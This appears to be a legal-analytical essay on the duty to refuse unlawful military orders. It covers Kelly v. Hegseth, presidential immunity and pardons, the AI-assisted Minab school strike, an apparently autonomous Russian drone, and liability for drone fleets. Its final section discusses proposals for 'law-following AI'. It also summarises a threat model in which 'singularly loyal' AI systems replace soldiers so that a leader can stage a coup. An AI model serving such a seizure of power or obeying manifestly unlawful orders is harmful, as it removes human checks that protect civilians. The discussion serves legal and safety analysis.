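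The government appealed on 24 February, and three judges heard the case on 7 May. Two were openly sceptical. *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly* (Cole, 2026) reported that one of them, Judge Nina Pillard, said the duty to refuse illegal orders is "taught at Annapolis to every cadet", and that the third judge, Karen Henderson, seemed at least somewhat sympathetic to the government. The appeal was still pending in mid-September, when RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026) reported that the injunction remained in force.

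### A case about speech

*Kelly v. Hegseth* is about whether the government may punish a retired officer for what he says in public. The judges do not have to decide whether the boat strikes were lawful or when a serving soldier may refuse an order, so even a complete victory for Kelly would not protect a drone operator who refused to fire. The government does not deny that soldiers can refuse illegal orders.

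The government relies mainly on *Parker v. Levy*, a 1974 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld the court-martial of Howard Levy, an army doctor who had publicly urged soldiers to refuse to go to Vietnam. The Court reasoned that the armed forces' need for obedience justifies limits on speech that would be unconstitutional outside the military. Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026) describes the main issue as whether this reasoning also applies to retired officers.

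Government lawyers argue that Kelly was speaking directly to troops during two controversial operations, not lecturing on military law, and that he wanted the troops to refuse to take part. There is some support for this inference, because Kelly said in an interview twelve days after the video that he would have refused to carry out the second strike. But at the hearing the government's lawyer conceded that Kelly had never told anyone to disobey a lawful order, and said that the claim about his intent was Hegseth's own inference, according to Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede that Sen. Kelly never said*.

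The National Institute of Military Justice, which filed a brief in support of Kelly, replies that the Constitution protects a true statement about public affairs whatever the speaker's motive. It also quotes the government's concession that retired officers may "question the legality of military operations". That concession is hard to reconcile with the censure. If Kelly may say that a strike was illegal, and may also say that troops can refuse illegal orders, it is difficult to see how saying both is an offence.

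The ruling could still indirectly affect the duty to refuse, because soldiers have to learn about that duty from somebody. Forty-one retired officers told Leon's court that many veterans were already staying out of public debate for fear of reprisals. But the appeal judges may uphold the injunction without settling what retired officers can say. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* reports that Judge Florence Pan suggested the judges need only reject the comparison with Levy. Serving soldiers, who have the most practical knowledge of these operations, would remain under the stricter rules either way.

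### What troops say they would do

In June 2025, before the boat strikes began, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American troops about refusing orders. Nine per cent said that they would "obey any order", another 9 per cent did not know, and 2 per cent had no comment. *Just follow orders or obey the law?*, by Carpenter and Santoso, presents these results as preliminary.

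The researchers also asked the troops to describe an unlawful order in their own words. About a quarter wrote of orders that were "obviously wrong", "obviously criminal" or "obviously unconstitutional", which is close to the legal test. Just over 40 per cent gave specific examples, most often harming civilians. More referred to international law than to American law as the standard. One respondent predicted that Trump would issue illegal orders, and another that "the new laws will allow it".

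The answers were much less reassuring when the questions were specific. Among troops who were first asked whether they would follow an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69 per cent said yes. Among those who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey unlawful orders, 56 per cent said yes. If half the sample received each version, the 13-point gap is about four standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. In another part of the survey, a reminder that shooting civilians violates international law raised willingness to disobey by 8 points. Depending on the order, between a third and a half of the troops said they would refuse to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or bomb the city.

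The 9 per cent figure is therefore easy to misread. Most troops accept that some orders must be refused, but a majority would still obey an order many lawyers would consider obviously criminal. They may not regard a nuclear strike as unlawful, or they may assume that an order from so high up has a good reason. The second explanation would be an example of the presumption of lawfulness.

Stated intentions are also a poor guide to behaviour. If troops behaved as they told the researchers, and each decided independently, an order to bomb the city would get through a chain of five people about 16 per cent of the time (0.69⁵), or 6 per cent after a reminder of the law. Those figures are unreliable because a respondent risks nothing by saying he would refuse, and he knows from the question that the city is full of civilians. A real order would come from a commander he knows, with a justification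 and perhaps a lawyer's approval, while his colleagues waited for him to act. On the other hand, some people who say they would obey might refuse when they saw the victims. The survey is better evidence that a reminder of the law changes answers, at least for a few minutes, than of how many soldiers would refuse.

Some respondents planned to refuse indirectly, by asking questions, creating a diversion or "becoming violently ill". Carpenter and Santoso cite the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who studied real cases and found that one soldier's disobedience, even if indirect, makes it easier for others to disobey. She also found that open refusal works best. A soldier who pretends to be ill keeps himself out of the crime, but his colleagues may not realise that he objected.

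### Immunity and pardons

A president who gives an illegal order is less exposed to prosecution in American courts than the people who carry it out. In July 2024, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. United States* that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using his core constitutional powers. For his other official acts he has at least presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that the case would not intrude on the functions of the presidency. He has no immunity for unofficial acts. The majority did not rule on an order to kill someone. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that a president who ordered navy commandos to assassinate a political rival would now be immune, and the majority dismissed such examples as fearmongering.

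This immunity is the opposite of the rule in Article 7 of the Nuremberg Charter, under which even a head of state could not use his position as a defense. It also differs from the law in South Korea, where a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. An American court trying a president for similar conduct would first have to decide whether his orders to the army were official acts.

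Only the president has immunity. A general who passes on his order, or a soldier who carries it out, can still go on trial, so the threat of punishment now falls mainly on subordinates. That threat might stop an illegal order, because the president needs subordinates to carry it out. In some ways they are a better target for deterrence than he is, since a president who expects to stay in power may not fear a trial.

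The pardon power weakens the threat of prosecution. A president can pardon any federal offence, including one tried by court-martial, even before anyone has been charged. The Supreme Court treated pardoning as one of a president's core powers, so a president could probably not be prosecuted for granting a pardon. In November 2019 Trump pardoned Clint Lorance, an army lieutenant convicted of murder for ordering his men to fire on Afghan civilians, and Mathew Golsteyn, an officer still awaiting trial for murder.

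A likely pardon can change whether a soldier is safer obeying or refusing an order, as an invented example shows. Suppose he thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the order is unlawful. If it is and he obeys, he has a 5 per cent chance of a twenty-year sentence, so his expected punishment for obeying is 0.7 × 0.05 × 20, or 0.7 years. If he refuses and the order is lawful, he serves two years, so his expected punishment for refusing is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 years. Refusing is therefore slightly safer. If he thinks there is an even chance of a pardon, the expected punishment for obeying falls to 0.35 years, and obeying is safer. The expected punishment for refusing stays the same, because a president has no reason to pardon someone for defying him.

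A presidential pardon does not cover offences under state law, so a soldier who unlawfully killed a protester in Los Angeles might still be tried in a California court, although he could claim immunity as a federal officer. Nor does a pardon bind foreign or international courts. These limits matter little to the crew of a drone over the Pacific, who are outside any state's territory and unlikely to be handed over to a foreign court. A soldier who is promised a pardon also has to trust the president to grant it, unless the pardon comes before the order.

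### Proposals for reform

Nohle proposes giving soldiers a right, enforceable in court, to refuse any order they honestly and reasonably believe exceeds the legal powers of the person who gave it. The right would cover atrocities, wars of aggression and wars that Congress had not authorised. It would have protected a guardsman who refused to go to Los Angeles, if a court thought his view of the law reasonable, without making him wait sixteen months for a final answer.

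The main objection to soldiers refusing orders is that it weakens civilian control of the military, because an army that picks which of its elected leaders' decisions to carry out takes some of their power. Nohle replies that the people also make the laws that limit a president's powers, so a soldier who enforces those limits is respecting the people's decision. She adds that soldiers owe obedience to their military superiors and not directly to the civilian government, so obedience is an imperfect tool of civilian control.

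Her first reply is good where the law is clear, but the legality of a deployment is often disputed. In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower took control of the Arkansas National Guard and sent paratroopers to escort black pupils into a school in Little Rock. Many white southerners sincerely believed that he had exceeded his powers, and some of their lawyers agreed. A soldier from Arkansas could have made a plausible case for refusing under Nohle's rule. The second reply is even weaker, because the president is the commander-in-chief and every military superior answers to him.

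Nohle also argues that a wider right would not cause mass disobedience. She cites research showing that soldiers fight mainly out of loyalty to their comrades and superiors, and that people tend to obey too much even when no law requires it. The survey supports her on this. A narrower version of her proposal would therefore be worth trying. A soldier who refused an order to use lethal force because he reasonably but wrongly believed it was illegal would lose his post but not go to prison. This would protect people who refuse to kill and still let the president replace them.

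A duty to record concerns would interfere less with civilian control. Anyone who doubted the legality of an operation would have to give their reasons in writing, and their superior would have to reply in writing before it continued, except in an emergency. Kurt Shulkitas has proposed a similar procedure for written constitutional objections. Such a procedure could not have helped the two survivors in September 2025, but it could have made a difference over a campaign of more than 70 strikes, because each objection would have alerted commanders to the legal doubts and made it harder for them to claim ignorance later.

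A soldier who writes down that he believes a strike is illegal and then takes part in the next one gives prosecutors their best evidence that he knew the strikes were illegal, so sensible soldiers would stop recording their objections. The duty would therefore need a rule that prosecutors may not use a soldier's objection against him, at least until he has received an answer. Someone independent would also have to read the objection, and an inspector general whose evaluation excludes legality would be of little use.

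## AI-chosen targets: who can refuse and who answers

A soldier who doubts that a boat strike is lawful can at least ask who picked the boat and on what evidence. His superiors may not know the answer if software helped pick the target, and if software picked it alone, there may be no soldier in a position to ask.

In February 2026 the United States destroyed a school in Iran after planners had relied on an AI decision-support system, software that recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. In July a Russian drone killed three people in Ukraine. Investigators there believe it was an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action after someone activates it.

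### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) reports at least 175 dead.

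The Pentagon's investigation was nearly complete by September, but public information about it comes from officials who spoke anonymously. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest.

The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 walls separated the school from the compound and the two had separate entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility when Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, prepared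 its first day of strikes.

Centcom used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs for planners and commanders. The school was entered in Maven under its old classification and became a recommended target for the first day. Staff used to need hours to prepare such target lists. Officials told Bloomberg, in an investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, that Maven reduced much of the work to several minutes. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a function that looks for such problems.

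It isn't publicly known how highly Maven ranked the school, who approved the strike, or whether anybody looked at a recent image first. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, says people keep the final decision. In Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), former officials blame human error, not the AI.

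They are right that the wrong label was years old and that staff working without AI could have trusted it too. But somebody might have noticed a playground in the hours that Maven saved. Hegseth had also cut Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and the team did not review the site. Officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

### A duty with nothing to trigger it

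Everyone who handled the Minab target still had a duty to refuse a manifestly unlawful order. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews all normally take part in an American strike, so at least as many people handled the order as handled President Yoon's order to clear the National Assembly. But an order to fire at a Revolutionary Guard naval facility on the first day of a war looks lawful to the crew that receives it.

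The older tests for manifestly unlawful orders don't help here. Halevy's black flag must be visible on the order or in the acts it requires, and the American test depends on what an ordinary person would have known in the same circumstances. A missile crew at sea knows roughly as little about its target as the gunners who shelled My Lai did. The strike was plainly wrong to anyone who saw the football pitch, but nothing in the order indicated that there was one.

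The duty to ask about an ambiguous order, which Walker-Munro describes, would have done little at Minab either. Malinki's officers learned a great deal by questioning him before the curfew at Kafr Qasim, but the Minab order was not ambiguous. A wrong database entry looks the same as a right one, and a computer's confident recommendation gives people less reason to question it.

The Australian statute that Walker-Munro quotes uses the standard of what a person could reasonably be expected to have known. Under that standard, a court might be strict with a targeting officer who never opened recent images that were available on his screen. But what a court can reasonably expect depends on how much time he had. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If ten lawyers had reviewed 1,000 targets in one eight-hour day, each target would have had less than five minutes of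 one lawyer's time, enough to read a summary but not to question the intelligence behind it. The real number of reviewers is not public. Livingstone also reports that Maven can draft legal justifications for strikes, so a lawyer who is supposed to check a target may be reading a justification that the software wrote.

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This fairly describes Minab, where people had the authority to stop the strike but lacked the facts that would have made them want to.

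The duty to check targets is more useful here. International humanitarian law requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* argues that a commander who relies on intelligence from others must still assess how reliable it is. If checking a thousand targets in a few days was not feasible, that should excuse the lawyer who had five minutes, but not the leaders who set the pace. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and a government should not be able to escape this duty by ordering more strikes than its staff can check.

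### What everybody knew, and what nobody knew

Investigators appointed by the United Nations Human Rights Council concluded in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. They found that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. They called the crime an indiscriminate attack and thought the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The State Department rejected the findings.

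Few lawyers doubt that the strike broke the law of war. As Just Security explains, misclassifying a school does not make it a military target. But Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, stresses that not every violation is a war crime. The *Rome Statute* punishes those who *intentionally* direct attacks at civilians or schools. Someone who honestly believes he is attacking a naval building does not intend to attack a school, however poor his reasons. On this basis, *AI, international law, and the Minab test* concludes that the strike was unlawful but not a war crime, and doubts that any American will be convicted. It also blames Iran for putting a school next to a base.

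Others think recklessness (knowingly taking a serious risk) is enough. Lawfare argues that people who acted recklessly enough over Minab may be guilty of a war crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness when it convicted Stanislav Galić, whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. But Cox (2021), in *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes*, reads the tribunals' decisions as accepting recklessness only under specific and limited conditions.

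Even on the wider view, prosecutors would need to find one person who both had the knowledge and took part in the strike. The analyst in 2019 knew that the site had changed, but nothing suggests that he took part in the attack seven years later. The planners in 2026 took part but may not have known about the change. Whoever cut the civilian-harm team made mistakes more likely but did not know about this one. A court that tries individuals cannot combine what these people knew to prove that one of them had a guilty mind.

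When no person meets the conditions of guilt for a wrongful killing, scholars call the result a responsibility gap. The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term in 2004 for machines whose behaviour nobody can predict because they keep learning after they leave the factory. Minab shows that a gap can also arise without such a machine, when enough people each rely on somebody else's work.

Command responsibility does not close this gap, because Admiral Cooper can answer for his subordinates' crimes only if one of them committed a crime. If nobody had the mental element, he had no crime to prevent or punish. A lesser charge would fit better, and Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026) suggests dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the American military code. Prosecutors would have to prove only that a person had a duty and culpably neglected it. This seems the most realistic route,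 but the civilian-harm review that nobody carried out was routine, not mandatory, so an officer who skipped it may have neglected no duty. The code also does not apply to Hegseth, who is a civilian.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. It hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a nineteen-year-old student, and two men in their forties, Oleksii Svyryn and Roman Karpii.

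Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* summarizes in detail the New York Times investigation of the attack. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the debris concluded that operators had sent the drone to that station, where its software chose the exact target. They think the software was looking for propane tanks. Earlier drones on both sides had used AI only for the final approach, after a person picked the target.

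The best evidence is the drones' software. Its developers had not encrypted it, so Ukrainian specialists could read the code and terrain photographs on a module, and they say it had learned to recognise and attack objects such as propane tanks. Some of the drones contained a Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer made by Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. The drones also had no antennas for remote control, but that proves little because a drone can fly a fixed route without them.

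It is less certain that this particular drone carried such a module. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the computer and its software were in the wreckage. Glavcom, a Ukrainian news site, quotes the New York Times as saying that debris from this attack and others contained Nvidia computers. But The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) traces the modules to other drones, and the two that reporters saw themselves came from earlier attacks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the drone as guided entirely by AI, but Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at a Washington research institute, said the deaths would be the first documented case of their kind with a Russian drone if the findings were confirmed.

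These are the conclusions of officers, experts and journalists, and no court has tested them. Prosecutors would have to identify the operators and their commanders, and prove what they knew about the software.

If the reports are right, the software's role makes little difference to guilt. People chose the petrol station and trained the software to look for propane tanks, so a drone that attacks a tank there has done roughly what its users wanted. Unless the station was a military target, for instance because it supplied troops, the operators can be guilty of attacking civilian property or civilians, just as if they had steered the drone by hand. Their commander would answer for them under ordinary command responsibility.

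The case would be harder if the operators had instead sent the drone to look for army lorries on a road outside the city, and it had flown to the petrol station because its software mistook a fuel tank for a lorry. Nobody would then have intended to attack the station.

### Could a machine be a subordinate?

Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, two international lawyers, argued for extending command responsibility in a 2020 article on autonomous cyber weapons. They apply the doctrine's requirements to such a weapon as if it were a human subordinate. This is appealing because the rule exists to keep commanders from ignoring what the dangerous forces under their control do, and a commander who replaces a platoon with drones still controls a dangerous force.

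On that approach, the three elements would apply to the imagined drone outside Zaporizhzhia as follows:

1. The commander has effective control if he can limit where and when the drone flies and what it may attack, or can call it back. A drone without antennas cannot be called back, so his control ends at launch.
2. He should have known if tests or earlier flights had shown that the software confused fuel tanks with lorries.
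3. He failed to take reasonable measures if he neither withdrew the drones nor had the fault corrected. Punishment would have to mean something like taking the model out of service.

Command responsibility applies to commanders who had effective control over subordinates, knew or should have known of their crimes, and failed to prevent or punish those crimes. The first two elements fit a drone surprisingly well, since a commander may have better records of its errors than of a sergeant's outbursts. The third fits less well because a drone doesn't learn from seeing another punished, as soldiers do from a court-martial.

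The main objection to applying command responsibility to drones is that a drone is not a subordinate and does not commit crimes. A drone that mistakes a fuel tank for a lorry has neither intent nor knowledge, so there is no offence for its commander to answer for. The *Rome Statute* also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused. This objection seems decisive under present law, so the proposal makes more sense as a suggestion for a new law.

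The alternative is to treat the commander as the user of a weapon. He is then liable for his own attack, like a gunner, and no court has to pretend that the drone committed a crime. The two approaches give different results only in the middle of the range:

| What the commander knew or wanted | As user of a weapon | If command responsibility covered machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He wanted the drone to kill civilians | Guilty | Guilty |
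| He knew it would kill civilians | Guilty | Guilty |
| He knew of a serious risk and launched it anyway | Disputed | Probably guilty |
| He did not know, but should have | Not guilty of a war crime | Guilty under the standard for military commanders |
| He had tested it properly and it failed unforeseeably | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The fourth row shows why the extension is attractive. A military commander can be convicted because he should have known what his soldiers were doing, whereas convicting the user of a weapon normally requires intent or knowledge. A commander therefore faces more legal risk when he sends careless soldiers than when he sends unreliable software.

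But the row also shows what is wrong with the extension. It would convict a commander of a war crime that nobody committed, on the ground that he was negligent about a piece of equipment. It would be more honest to create a separate offence of deploying a weapon recklessly or negligently, with its own penalties. This offence would also cover procurement officers and ministers, who often know more about a system's faults than the officer who launches it.

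The last row is the clearest case of the responsibility gap. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it is unfair to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine for what a truly autonomous weapon does, and that using one is therefore wrong. His conclusion is too strong if it covers every accident, because guns and missiles also fail unforeseeably, and people accept that some deaths in war are nobody's crime. It is more convincing for a weapon that nobody could test properly. The law could, however, punish a commander for knowingly taking the risk of launching a weapon he can't predict.

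### A ruler orders a fleet to fire on protesters

The gap is much smaller when a leader wants people killed. Suppose a president controls four hundred armed drones from a terminal in his office. Twenty thousand unarmed people fill the square outside parliament. He orders the drones to fire on everyone still there after ten minutes, and they kill sixty. There is no armed conflict, so the law of war does not apply, and no soldier or policeman handles the order.

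The simplest charge is murder under national law. The president caused the deaths by giving the command that set off the shooting. A defence lawyer might say that the software chose which sixty people died. If a guard on the Berlin Wall had chosen them, German courts would have had to explain how a leader can kill through a free and responsible adult. Software is not a responsible adult, so its choice does not break the link between the president and the deaths, any more than the trip wire of an SM-70 would.

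He also had the mental element, because he meant to kill whoever stayed in the square. It makes no difference that he did not know their names. He could not claim a lawful justification either, because people who refuse to go home pose no immediate danger to anyone's life.

The other charges are harder, or impossible:

| Basis of liability | Required element | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct perpetrator of murder | He caused the deaths and intended them, without justification | All met |
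| Direct perpetrator of a crime against humanity | The same, as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that he knew about | Depends on the scale and on what else his government did |
| Ordering a crime | Another person carried out or attempted the crime | Not met |
| Indirect perpetrator | He committed the crime through another person | Not met |
| Command responsibility | Subordinates under his effective control committed a crime | Not met |

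If a court treated the drones as subordinates, the other elements of command responsibility would be easy to prove, since the commander had full control, knew what was about to happen and did nothing to prevent it. But the charge would add nothing, because he is already guilty of the killing itself.

A leader who orders an AI system to shoot people cannot use the superior orders defence, because nobody ordered him to do it. A decree legalising the shooting would probably not protect him in the German courts that convicted Erich Honecker's colleagues over killings at the East German border. His office would not protect him at the ICC, although an American president could claim immunity at home for official acts.

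The evidence might also be better. Prosecutors had no written order from Alberto Fujimori, but the drones' control system could hold the exact wording and time of this president's order. That record would make him easier to convict than any other leader in these cases, provided that he lost power before deleting it.

The president is also much harder to stop. The South Korean officers delayed carrying out President Yoon's order to remove lawmakers until the lawmakers had voted. In the square, no subordinate receives the president's order, so nobody between the order and the first shot has a duty to refuse it.

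A cleverer president might tell the system only to clear the square by six o'clock, and the system might work out that shooting is the quickest way. A court could still convict him if he knew that deaths would follow in the ordinary course of events, for example because he had seen the same system do this in a simulation. If he had seen nothing of the kind, he would have the same defence as the Minab planners. Leaders have long given vague orders for this reason, but the men who received them sometimes asked what they meant. If a system doesn't ask, the order stays vague, and the leader can more easily claim that he didn't know what would follow.

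### Those who build, arm and maintain the fleet

The people who build, load and maintain the drones act before or after the shooting, and their duties depend on what they know when they act.

A company's engineers have the weakest duty to refuse. The customary duty to disobey binds combatants, and a civilian programmer is free to resign but is rarely obliged to. He can still be liable as an accessory. The ICC requires that he helped for the purpose of making the crime easier, and someone who writes navigation software for many customers would not meet that test. Many national laws require only that he knew what he was helping with. An engineer told to train the drones to recognise unarmed demonstrators as targets would meet that requirement.

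States that have joined the first Additional Protocol must also examine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. That duty falls on the state, not the engineer, and a government that plans to shoot its own citizens is unlikely to examine the plan carefully.

The soldiers who load live ammunition are in much the same position as those who fixed the SM-70s to the fence. They normally arm drones to defend the country and have no reason to refuse. But if they get the same order, with a map of the square, on the afternoon of the protest, they are helping with an obvious crime.

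The ground crews have the best opportunity to refuse. A small drone can fly for perhaps half an hour and carries little ammunition, so after the first attack somebody has to change the batteries and reload. By then the whole country knows what the drones have done. The duty to refuse, which bound nobody while the drones were firing, now binds everyone on the airfield. Refusing would be too late to save the sixty people already killed, but it could prevent a second attack. A ruler who wanted to prevent such a refusal would automate the airfield as well, so the number of people needed to reload a drone deserves as much attention as whether a person approves each shot.

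The law is less clear about an officer who could switch the drone fleet off. The duty to refuse only forbids him to take part in an unlawful attack, and command responsibility only obliges him to restrain his subordinates, which do not include drones. If he does nothing, his guilt depends on whether national law or his job description obliges him to act. A legislature could close this gap with one sentence requiring anyone in charge of such a switch to use it to stop a manifestly unlawful attack.

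### American policy and the talks at the United Nations

The main American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgment in advance, when deciding where to send the weapon, for how long and against what, so the directive does not require a person to approve every target, though it is often misread that way. If a weapon cannot finish its attack within the limits its operators intended, it must stop or get further input from them.

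Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before use. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

Hegseth's memo of 9 January 2026 on AI strategy, however, calls for an "AI-first" force and starts a project on AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. It also creates a board that can waive internal requirements not set by statute. The memo did not repeal the directive, and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, announced at the end of February, still cited the 2023 text. But no statute requires the directive's reviews, so the board could waive them. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes the directive, which is a weaker safeguard than requiring the reviews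 by law.

Neither document would have helped much in the two main examples here. The directive covers weapons, but at Minab the AI was in the planning software, and the Tomahawks flew to a target that people had approved. The directive also binds only the Defense Department, so it would not stop a police force from buying its own fleet.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the United Nations convention on indiscriminate weapons. A group of experts had until the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026, to agree on elements of a new instrument. Its working draft would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and regulate the rest, including by requiring human judgement and control. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block an agreement. In November 2025, a General Assembly committee voted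 156 to five for a resolution backing this work, with the United States and Russia among those opposed.

Even a strong agreement in Geneva would not cover the protesters in the square, because the convention applies to armed conflicts and explicitly excludes riots and other internal disturbances.

### The frightened soldier

The best argument for autonomous weapons is that people often behave badly in war. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually obey the law of war more reliably than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until there is clear evidence that a figure in a doorway is armed. It does not get angry when soldiers on its side die. It could also record what the soldiers around it do. Arkin cites an American military survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which only 55 per cent of soldiers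 and 40 per cent of marines said they would report a colleague for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

Some of the killing in these cases fits his argument. Captain Medina's company attacked My Lai the morning after a memorial service for its dead, and a drone would not have been motivated by revenge. Software that can tell a child from an armed man could in principle hold fire where an SM-70 or a terrified private would not.

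Fear explains little of the killing in these cases. Calley's platoon met no resistance at My Lai, and Shalom Ofer knew that the people he stopped at Kafr Qasim were villagers coming home. Most of the killers were obeying orders or carrying out a policy, and a machine without fear would have obeyed too, unless somebody had designed it to refuse.

A soldier who panics endangers the people in front of him, but a software fault can affect every drone that runs the software. A drone doesn't panic, but it can still act on wrong information. Any drone relying on the American database would have attacked the school in Minab. The drones in Zaporizhzhia had reportedly been trained to recognize propane tanks, but no published evidence suggests they were trained to look for people standing beside the tanks.

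Arkin's claim may still prove right for some tasks. A fair test would compare civilian deaths from autonomous and human attacks in similar conditions, but armies have not published the data this requires. The test would also have to count separately the attacks in which the weapon did exactly what its owner wanted, because in those the owner's intentions matter far more than the weapon's accuracy.

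## Proposals to put refusal into machines or contracts

A president who controls armed drones from his own terminal can open fire without going through anyone who has a duty to refuse unlawful orders. Engineers could restore that check by building AI systems that refuse illegal orders, or the companies that supply the systems could prohibit certain government uses by contract. A contract of this kind led to a dispute in 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

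### Conscience and fear

A subordinate may refuse a criminal order because he thinks it is wrong or because he fears prison. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents working for a government may follow unlawful orders much more willingly than human officials do, unless somebody designs them not to. They call such agents "AI henchmen".

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) apply the argument to whole armies in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought. They write that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, but that a leader could replace these people with AI systems that are "singularly loyal" to him. He might not need to replace many of them, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Afterwards he could replace his own supporters too, so that none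 could turn on him. The report came out in April 2025 and concerns AI far more capable than the systems of that time.

Suppose an American warden wants his guards to beat an inmate who has sued him. Some guards may refuse because the order disgusts them. Others may fear the consequences, since federal law makes it a crime for an official to wilfully violate someone's constitutional rights and lets the inmate sue the guards for damages. Any guard who takes part could later testify against the warden in return for a lighter sentence.

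Now suppose robots guard the prison and do whatever the warden tells them. They have no conscience and cannot fear prosecution, and both of those laws apply only to persons. The warden is still guilty, because federal law treats someone who wilfully causes a crime as if he had committed it. But the law can now deter only the warden, who wants the beating to happen.

A prison warden may escape conviction by telling guards only to keep the cell block quiet, instead of ordering them to beat inmates. A president who tells his drones only to clear the square might be protected in the same way. Human guards who beat inmates under the vague order are still guilty, but if the guards are robots, there may be nobody to convict. A robot designed to obey the law would refuse an explicit order to beat inmates and would not beat them to carry out a vague one.

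O'Keefe and his co-authors worry most about government work because legal immunities often protect officials and the state. One of their imagined cases, "Cyber SEAL Team Six", recalls Justice Sotomayor's example of the navy commandos.

### Legal duties for software

O’Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", an AI agent that serves its user loyally but refuses to break the law for them. Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules into code, which works for a speed limit but not for a word like "reasonable". O’Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can already read statutes and reason about them with some reliability. A future agent could look up the relevant law, follow changes in it and consult a lawyer in a hard case.

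One proposal would have the law impose duties directly on AI agents. The law now addresses only human beings, and regulates even companies and governments through the people who act for them. An agent could have legal duties without being a legal person, so it would not need to own property, bring lawsuits or go to prison. The duties would give engineers a standard to design to and let courts say that an agent did something illegal.

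The duties would be about as broad as those that bind people, and in settings such as government they would include core parts of constitutional and criminal law. For an armed drone, the obvious starting point is the law on homicide and war crimes. Constitutional law is harder to apply because many of its rules limit what a government may do, and a single drone may be unable to determine whether parliament approved its mission.

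Most serious crimes also have a mental element, and critics can object that software has no mind. A court could respond by using an objective test, treating the agent as intending whatever a reasonable person in its position would have expected to happen. It could instead examine the information the agent had and the plan it produced. Or a legislature could drop the mental element for AI agents, as it already does for people who commit some minor offences. Suppose a planning agent had the 2018 image of the football pitch at Minab in its data, identified the building as a school, and recommended it as a target anyway. If the court looked at the agent's information and plan, the agent would count as knowing that the building was a school, even if no officer knew. The agent's written reasoning would be useful evidence, but not conclusive, because a model's explanation of an answer does not always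 match the process that produced it.

If a legislature adopted this idea, it could also change command responsibility. A statute that made an agent's act an offence would supply the crime that command responsibility requires when a drone kills, and the commander could be liable for failing to prevent it. But the commander might blame the agent for everything. O'Keefe and his colleagues propose adding to the liability of developers and users, not replacing it, and any statute would have to say so.

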